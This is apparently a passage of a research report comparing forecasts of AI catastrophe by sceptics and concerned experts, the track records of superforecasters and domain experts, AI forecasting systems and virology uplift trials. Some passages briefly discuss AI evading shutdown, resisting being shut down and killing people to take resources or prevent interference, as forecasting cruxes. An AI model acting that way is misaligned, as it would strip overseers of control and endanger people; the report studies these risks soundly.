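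For the median pair, it would remove about 5% of the disagreement. This pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |

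A yes would make both of them more worried, but Yael would move much further, so the gap would grow. A no would shrink it. FRI's rule combines their chances of a yes into 22.2%, and the expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The crux therefore narrows the gap by about one percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues give the new gap as 21.48 points, apparently by reducing the old one by 5.35%. But 5.35% is the fall in their logarithmic measure of disagreement, and the gap in percentage points falls by slightly less than that.

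The saving is small because Yael's possible future credences, like Carlsmith's, must average out to the current one (0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%). The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, which lowers the combined chance from Yael's 31.5% to 22.2%. Multiplying that 9.3-point drop by the 11.1 points between Yael's two possible credences gives the one point saved.

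A large saving would therefore require two people who, like Alice and Bob, disagree sharply about the crux and would both change their minds a great deal on learning the answer. The real groups did disagree about the METR question, giving probabilities of 25% and 1%. But a yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to 1%, and a no would lower the median concerned participant's estimate only from 25% to about 23%, so most of their disagreement would remain either way.

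Sceptics' low estimates also limit how likely they can think a large upward revision is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

The same reasoning explains why some questions would widen a disagreement. For the question about alignment researchers, the median pair was Riley at 30% and Claire at 0.0000001%. Riley gave a 20% chance to the researchers becoming much less worried, which would lower Riley's credence to 15%. Claire gave it a 1% chance and would not move either way. Because the combined chance is so low, the researchers probably do not become much less worried, and Riley rises to 33.8%, away from Claire. A crux tends to be convergent when the worried person thinks bad news is more likely than the sceptic does, and divergent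 when the worried person is the more hopeful of the two.

Pairs varied widely around the median. For Riley and another sceptic, Flint, the METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement. For some other pairs it would remove none or add to it, partly because a few concerned participants would find a yes reassuring, reasoning that evaluators who could catch such abilities by 2030 would be doing their job well.

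Events by 2030 may together close more than 5% of the gap, because FRI measured one question at a time and did not ask how people would respond to several surprising answers together. Some of the answers are probably related, so their effects cannot just be added up. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that better questions may exist and that, with so few participants, many of their rankings could be due to chance.

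### Can people predict their own changes of mind?

All these measures assume that participants know how they would react to events that have not happened, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. FRI twice asked participants how their forecasts would change if two AI disasters occurred within three years of each other, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second ten times as bad. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise their probability of existential catastrophe to 37%. When FRI asked for a more careful forecast taking about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Individual answers to the longer version included 6% and 90%.

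Members of the concerned group also often expected AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because governments and the public were paying more attention.

A conditional question can also mean different things to different people. When asked to imagine that an AI has resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a trivial case that only just meets the definition. They would then seem to disagree about how much the event matters, although they might react the same way if it happened. The figures for individual cruxes are therefore better treated as rough indications than as measurements.

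### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the longer run. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a much longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, and a collapse in human well-being to below 4 out of 10 on a scale of how people rate their lives.

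| Chance that AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up exactly because they are medians. The groups' forecasts for the whole period were close, but the concerned group expected almost all of the danger in this century and the sceptics expected most of it later. They also differed about what form it would take. The concerned group's median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. The sceptics were slightly more pessimistic about a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, at 4% compared with 2%.

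Agreement about the next thousand years deserves little weight as a forecast, since nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead. It is more useful as evidence that the sceptics were not confident AI would stay harmless. Their median probability that AI able to outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work would be developed by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they thought that important tasks would still need humans, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that people might choose not to deploy such systems widely. They gave that last possibility a 20.4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

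The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". The dates are hard to interpret. A commenter on FRI's summary asked whether the question covered people who follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into AIs. The commenter also thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and found the study's focus on extinction potentially misleading.

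The groups also disagreed about what goals advanced AI would have. Sceptics thought that only a small share of possible goals would give an AI a reason to kill everyone. One of them asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI might kill people without hating them, either while taking the resources it needed or to stop them from interfering.

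The possibility that people in remote places would survive explains only part of the gap. FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Several sceptics did not find such a figure reassuring. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one wrote. Another thought that a 1% chance of this disaster called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". FRI did not ask the whole group what risk would justify action, but these individual remarks suggest that a funder should not assume that someone with a low forecast considers the problem unimportant.

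### Theory and precedent

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, meaning general habits of reasoning that go beyond AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group, pointing out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, thought it was the claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than itself.

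Teshi, a concerned participant, described the sceptics' approach as "default-success". The sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, gave each a probability and multiplied these to get a small probability of extinction. Teshi took a "default-failure" approach, listing the things that must go right for humanity to survive and getting a small probability of survival. The reviewers of Carlsmith's premises had a similar dispute.

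The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and gave more weight to how slowly technology had usually changed society, while the concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to a technology with no close precedent. Sceptics wanted demonstrations, which is why the METR question could raise their median credence tenfold while a theoretical solution to alignment would leave it unchanged. The same solution would lower the median concerned participant's credence from 25% to 2%.

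This explanation fits the comments well, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the others. It comes mainly from FRI's reading of the discussions, and any disagreement the other explanations don't cover can be labelled a difference in worldview. FRI also recruited the two groups in different ways, so their habits may reflect training or social circles. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. A better test would have the same people discuss a dispute unrelated to AI, to see whether they divide in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest similar research.

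### What would settle the cruxes

For the METR question to resolve as yes, an evaluator must conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or in a close simulation. An incident in which a model does one of these things is not enough. The evaluator decides what counts as effective, and if several evaluators disagree, a panel decides. The question can resolve as yes on any day before the deadline at the end of 2030, but it can't resolve as no until then.

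The question's wording is open to interpretation. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader suggested that the requirement to evade shutdown could be read in a way that makes it much harder to meet than the others for the largest models, which depend on specialised hardware. The reader thought it would take the equivalent of a team of human engineers. James, a sceptic in the study, had the opposite concern, that models might have the three abilities in a very weak form. He also thought that a yes would prompt people to work harder on safety. Two people could therefore accept the evaluator's conclusion and still disagree about whether it was alarming.

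Other cruxes depend on people's opinions. One is whether the XPT superforecasters' median will have reached 5% when they are surveyed again in 2030, and another is whether a panel chosen by the concerned side would judge that alignment has a solution in principle. These are weaker tests for anyone who distrusts the people giving the answers.

Each group's forecasts of the cruxes can be scored once the deadlines pass. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a better record on events up to 2030 should count in favour of a group's forecast for 2100. How the cruxes resolve will not alone show whether anyone has changed their mind as predicted. To find out, FRI would have to ask the same 22 people for their credences again and compare them with those they gave in 2023.

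## How accurate have superforecasters and experts been in other fields?

Most of the cruxes about AI will stay open until 2030, but superforecasters and domain experts both have records on resolved questions in politics, public health and economics. These records are the main reason people trust superforecasters and doubt experts. They show a smaller difference between the two groups than the best-known claims suggest.

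### Tetlock's study of political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock spent about two decades asking people who advised or commented on politics for a living to put probabilities on future events. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* puts the total at almost 300 experts and more than 28,000 predictions. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock could compare the experts' forecasts with giving every outcome the same probability, and with simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue.

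The experts did little better than if they had assigned equal probabilities to every outcome, and worse than the statistical rules. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* cites a similar finding, that people struggled to beat simple actuarial models even in their own fields, as a reason to try to improve such forecasts. Experts who drew on many theories and sources did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

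The book also reported that experts did no better than "dilettantes". Gavin Leech, a researcher who later reviewed the evidence on forecasters and experts, found that the main comparison was between people with doctorates forecasting in their own area and people with doctorates forecasting outside it. Many readers took "dilettantes" to mean well-informed amateurs, and Tetlock does not define the term until the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than experts or dilettantes. The study is therefore good evidence that specialising in a region adds little to a general training in politics, but it does not show that knowledge is useless. It also could not compare experts with superforecasters, because nobody had yet identified any.

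### What made the Good Judgment Project accurate

Tetlock's next large study was the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes Tetlock as writing that the project's forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These percentages, like similar ones throughout the literature, are reductions in the Brier score.

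Selecting skilled forecasters made a large difference to accuracy. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) measured how much this skill improved accuracy once the project had combined many people's forecasts into one. In the tournament's last year, some participants gave probabilities directly in team polls. Others traded in a prediction market, where a contract pays out if an event happens and its price serves as the probability. The table gives average Brier scores on 136 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2.

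| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |

The superforecasters won even though the ordinary groups were more than three times as large, but the gain was modest in absolute terms. On yes-or-no questions, the ordinary teams scored about the same as a perfectly calibrated person who was 89% sure of every answer would, and the superforecasters scored about the same as one who was 91% sure.

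These figures also help separate superforecasters' skill from the benefit of having able teammates, which was a problem in the project's earlier results. People in the market worked alone, and 98 of its 122 superforecasters had also worked alone the year before. They still beat ordinary traders by 20%, so good teammates cannot explain the whole advantage. Their flattering title and greater experience may explain some of it, however. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that year.

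The project also gave some randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training on avoiding common biases and starting from base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The trained group was more accurate in all four years. Kokotajlo notes that trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question, so part of the benefit of training may have come from updating more often. Working in teams helped too, with teams on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

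The project's last advantage was aggregation. Its algorithm used only recent forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records. Among ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. The algorithm then pushed the average, *p*, away from 50% using the formula

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

This last step moves the average further from 50%, because forecasters who lean the same way for partly different reasons have more evidence together than any one of them has alone. The exponent *a* was 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns an average of 70% into 78%, and 1.32 for superforecasters, which turns 70% into 75%.

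Selecting good forecasters improved accuracy more than aggregating forecasts did. A plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts scored 15% better than the full aggregation algorithm applied to ordinary teams. IARPA (2017) also highlighted the tournament's finding that averaging the forecasts of people with the best records is more accurate than relying on individuals.

All of this skill concerns the near future. The median question stayed open for 82 days.

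### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. People have repeated the figure ever since, usually as a claim about superforecasters.

The evidence they cite is an unpublished comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. US intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market on a classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there, trading points instead of money. Goldstein compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The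 analysts' market had a Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method had 0.15, an improvement of 34.7%.

Ignatius cannot have relied on the finished comparison, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared. Good Judgment executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point this out and say they do not know what he had seen.

A more serious problem is that Goldstein did not test superforecasters separately. The project's best method pooled thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin and Arb (2022) at first wrote that superforecasters had outperformed the analysts, which is a common mistake. They corrected the review after a reader objected, and Good Judgment later confirmed that the reader was right. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that the company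 has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Atanasov and colleagues, who include Tetlock and Mellers, still cite Goldstein's comparison as evidence that superforecasters in teams beat analysts who had access to classified information.

How the project did against the analysts' market depended heavily on how it combined its forecasts:

| Good Judgment Project's forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
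|---|---|
| Best aggregation method | 34.7% more accurate |
| Prediction market | About 10% more accurate, not statistically significant |
| Plain average | Less accurate |

The second row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison because it compares two markets. The 10% comes from *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by Leech and Yagudin for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They attribute much of the larger gap to the project's aggregation method and suspect that the same method would have improved the analysts' forecasts a good deal, though nobody has tested this. Goldstein also picked the best method after seeing the results, but several others came within 2% of it. Yagudin helps run Samotsvety, the forecasting team that reviewed Carlsmith's report, so he had no obvious reason to play down what forecasters can do.

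Aggregation may explain less of the gap than he and Leech suggest. In the year of Goldstein's comparison, every superforecaster in the project worked in the team polls and none traded in its ordinary markets, so the 10% figure comes from comparing analysts with ordinary volunteers. The increase from 10% to 34.7% reflects the inclusion of superforecasters as well as a better method. The following year's scores separate the two effects. Moving ordinary forecasters from a market to a team poll improved accuracy by 6%, which was small enough to be chance, while replacing ordinary traders with superforecasters improved it by 20%.

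It is also unclear how much of the analysts' forecasting was in their own areas of expertise. They chose their own questions, and some may have treated the market as a game or a break from their usual subject. Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting in government, said in a comment on the review that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

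Analysts normally forecast by writing reports, not by trading in a market, and the reports mostly use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had five analysts read 41 reports and estimate the probabilities that the reports' writers had in mind for 99 forecasts. The analysts' market was significantly more accurate than these estimates. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion. According to Leech and Yagudin, he found a correlation of 0.98 between the five readers' accuracy when interpreting the reports and the accuracy of their own forecasts. The reports' measured accuracy therefore depended on who read them.

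Secret information can still be decisive. In early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable", and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not put the risk above 50% until mid-February. Days before the battle of Kyiv, forecasters gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, acknowledges in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that his forecasters add little when there isn't much public information.

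The 30% figure therefore does not measure superforecasters against experts. Goldstein did find that volunteers with ordinary news sources roughly matched analysts who could read classified reports, which is still impressive.

### Epidemiologists, forecasters and the public

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* compared forecasts made in April 2020 by 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. Participants made four predictions about the pandemic at the end of that year, and for each gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. A calibrated person's ranges would contain about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and the experts badly underestimated the pandemic. The public did worse, including the quarter who scored highest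 on a test of numeracy.

Experts did less well against practised forecasters. IFP reports that Metaculus users overall beat a panel of experts at predicting American cases and deaths. Metaculus users choose to forecast in their free time and get regular scores, so they are very different from a sample of the public.

The best direct comparison tested health experts and experienced forecasters on 217 questions about infectious disease, on a platform run by the forecasting company Hypermind. The forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had volunteered, so they may have been better at forecasting than most of their colleagues. If so, the usual gap is larger than 3%. Leech and Yagudin found no other study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and this one was an unpublished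 extension of earlier work.

They also list reasons to be careful with the rest of the literature. Some studies had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast. In others, the experts had aims besides accuracy. For instance, an official at an agency that funds research has reason to sound hopeful about the agency's projects, so poor forecasts from that official may reveal little about what he or she privately believes.

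### Social scientists and simple models

Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two forecasting tournaments on social science topics such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. Teams received data on past trends and made monthly forecasts of each measure for a year. The first tournament had 86 teams. The second began six months later with 120 teams and let participants revise their forecasts using new data.

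On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a historical average or a straight-line trend. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had published on the subject, included people from different disciplines, or used simple models and past data.

Experts did better in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018). The experiment paid people to alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes, under incentives that ranged from ordinary piece rates to payments for charity and appeals to competition. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work under 15 of these treatments. The average of their forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual academics.

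As a group, the academics predicted the size of the effects better than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness. Among the academics, seniority, citations and field did not predict accuracy. A funder would therefore have gained no accuracy by choosing academics by reputation, but would have gained a lot by averaging all of their forecasts.

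### When subject knowledge helped

*How generalizable is good judgment?* describes professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated, like weather forecasters. All three groups get regular, clear feedback. Parole officers, judges and investment managers, however, have made inaccurate predictions despite their experience. A judge, for instance, may never learn how a different decision would have turned out.

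Expertise can also become less useful when conditions change. Goodspeed (2022), in *Trust the Experts?*, compared professional forecasts of American inflation with those of ordinary consumers from 1960 to 2022. Professionals were generally more accurate when inflation was low and stable, but consumers were more accurate when it was high (above about 3.5%) or moving from one regime to another. This is only one economic series, but it suggests that experts who do well in normal times may not do well when conditions break with the past.

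Overall, the studies suggest that people with both subject knowledge and forecasting skill do best. The infectious-disease comparison fits this pattern, and social scientists who knew their subject also did better when they kept to simple methods. Leech and Yagudin suspect that it does not take much to become a top forecaster, and that a subject expert with basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly could match the best, though they give this a probability of only 33%. They put a 40% probability on expertise helping significantly in technical fields such as machine learning.

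Experts are also useful in ways that a Brier score does not measure. Michael Story, a superforecaster, recalled that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, valued explanations of how the virus was spreading more than forecasts of case numbers. A probability alone does not show which assumption to question or what action might change the outcome.

### AI forecasting systems

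Language models have recently become good enough at forecasting that researchers compare them with skilled people. In these comparisons, "expert" usually means an expert forecaster, not someone who knows the subject. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores appeared to beat those of the human crowd but were significantly worse than those of a group of top forecasters.

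FRI runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. In an early round of 200 questions, superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). Half of the overall score now comes from "dataset questions" about regularly published figures, and the other half from questions on four public forecasting sites.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that these are disproportionately dataset questions and questions with the shortest deadlines. Some questions from forecasting sites resemble the dataset questions, such as those about the price of a commodity on a given date. A model could do well on these by extending trends, without being good at judging a new political crisis. Good Judgment sells forecasts by humans, so it has an interest in this argument, but anyone can check how the questions are distributed.

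Metaculus has run its own comparisons of AI models with human forecasters. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that in May 2026 the best unmodified model was approaching the site's crowd forecast but was still far below its professional forecasters. Several companies add a scaffold to such models, which is a program that gives the model tools and takes it through a long research process. An earlier Metaculus study found that a scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

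Alexander combined these findings to estimate that the best systems would score about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for the professionals. At the recent rate of improvement, 0.9 points a month, the systems would catch up in about six months. This projection adds the gain from scaffolds, measured about nine months before he wrote, to a trend line for models without them.

People and machines also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. Alexander calls this a statistical dead heat. But the best of many entries in a contest of this length has usually been lucky as well as skilled, and partway through the summer Cup one of Preseen's systems was in 40th place. Only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again, along with two of its machines.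 At that point, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a machine would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win some Cup before 2030. Preseen's system did beat every human in a separate Metaculus tournament on finance.

The most striking claims are less well supported. One founder told Alexander his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but offers no audited accounts. Even real profits would not prove superior judgment, because a machine can search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets every week, while a person with equally good judgment might need several hours to find and analyse one.

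The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be and skilled people are already close to that limit. If they are right, AI will catch up with superforecasters and then stay level with them. Alexander thinks another year or two of results should show whether the prediction is correct.

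A system only as good as a superforecaster would still be a much cheaper judge. Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute forecast from a system made by a company called FutureSearch, on whether a new project would halve the rate of respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. The forecast was 7%. The forecast from Preseen's system was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the systems may rely on similar models and the same public sources, and none of the forecasts can be scored until 2040.

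Alexander also asked both systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, which people in his own movement are working towards. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 1% and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. He did not accept these forecasts because he thought such a treaty was unlike the questions the systems had forecast well. He admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's failure to trust AI forecasters.

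## Which group has forecast AI progress more accurately?

AI experts came closer than superforecasters on the XPT's main AI questions, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four results. Three are scores on tests for comparing language models: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

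| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but neither group did well. If the Olympiad question had been a simple yes-or-no one, the experts' forecast of 8.6% would have received a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% a score of 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

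All four results depend heavily on how fast language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would probably have missed all of them. Multiplying the ratios in the last column gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the results are independent. If the four count as a single surprise, the factor is between two and four, which is useful evidence but far from conclusive. A funder who had found the two groups equally credible on AI would then give the experts between 68% and 79% of the weight.

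In the tournament, the two groups gave nearly the same median forecasts for how AI would do on these three tests by 2030, but the experts assigned more probability to results far above the median.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked earlier forecasts of AI test scores, from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress then, on tests such as MATH. Steinhardt placed the true scores in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

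### Why the groups' overall scores were so close

Across all 38 resolved questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts answered questions in their own fields, so the comparison did not put them at a disadvantage.

The four AI results make up only about a tenth of the resolved questions. Many of the others were about unlikely events that did not happen, and forecasters' scores on these barely differ. A forecast of 1% for such an event gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and a forecast of 3% gets 0.0009.

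The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups were far too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

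In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters had missed. It may also be that specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and that AI happened to be the field where optimism made forecasts more accurate. The climate experts were different people, so their errors don't prove that the AI experts were lucky. But a funder who had always sided with the specialists when they expected faster change would have relied on the less accurate forecasts for climate technology.

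Both groups had some skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile. Yet individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

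FRI attributes the simple rules' success to the choice of questions. Many were about slow-moving quantities or rare events, where a rule that expects nothing unusual will usually be right. The rules' overall success is therefore no reason to think that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold, since in 2022 AI systems had little record at the contest to extend.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

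The participants with the best short-run accuracy were not consistently more or less worried about risks by 2100 than the others. To see whether it would help a funder to ask those who had done best by 2025 about 2100, FRI divided the participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared the quarters' estimates of various risks. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

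The mix of questions probably explains some of this. A participant could score well by correctly predicting that rare disasters would not happen and that hydrogen would stay expensive, without having a view on whether people could control an AI system more capable than themselves. Even the questions on AI tests concern how fast abilities improve, and people can agree on that and still disagree about what such a system would do.

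Chance also makes a real connection between skill and worry hard to detect. A score based on 38 questions, many of them related, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.2, because the noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of that share. In a group of 150 people, chance alone will often produce correlations of 0.1 in either direction. FRI could have missed a modest link, though the data contain no evidence of one.

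More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that experts did (99% against 91%).

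### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Biology offers a clearer test, because researchers have measured both how well language models answer questions about viruses and how much they help people in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and think tank researchers, and more than half had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

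The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. FRI then asked how this would change if AI reached various abilities. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

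Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's model o3 and found that it already did by April 2025. Both groups had again expected progress to be slower than it was, this time by at least five years.

The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

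#### A trial with novices

A language model that scores highly on a written test may not make a beginner any better at laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this with 153 novices over eight weeks. It gave them materials and minimal instructions for three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in the cells. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models available in summer 2025, including some models with their biological safeguards removed.

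Before the results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. The table gives their median predictions, taken from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
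| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Ten of the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Perhaps the virologists did worse because people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it is to learn.

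The samples were small, however. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, although the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of their resamples. The trial's percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so it might have missed a modest benefit from the models.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The superforecasters' tendency to expect less change made them less accurate on the XPT's AI tests but more accurate on the laboratory result. Neither group has been more accurate at forecasting both AI's progress on tests and its progress in practical use.

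#### What happened to the risk estimates

The trial's results gave forecasters a reason to lower their estimates of risk. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Those who had predicted the trial's results most accurately started slightly lower than the rest, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

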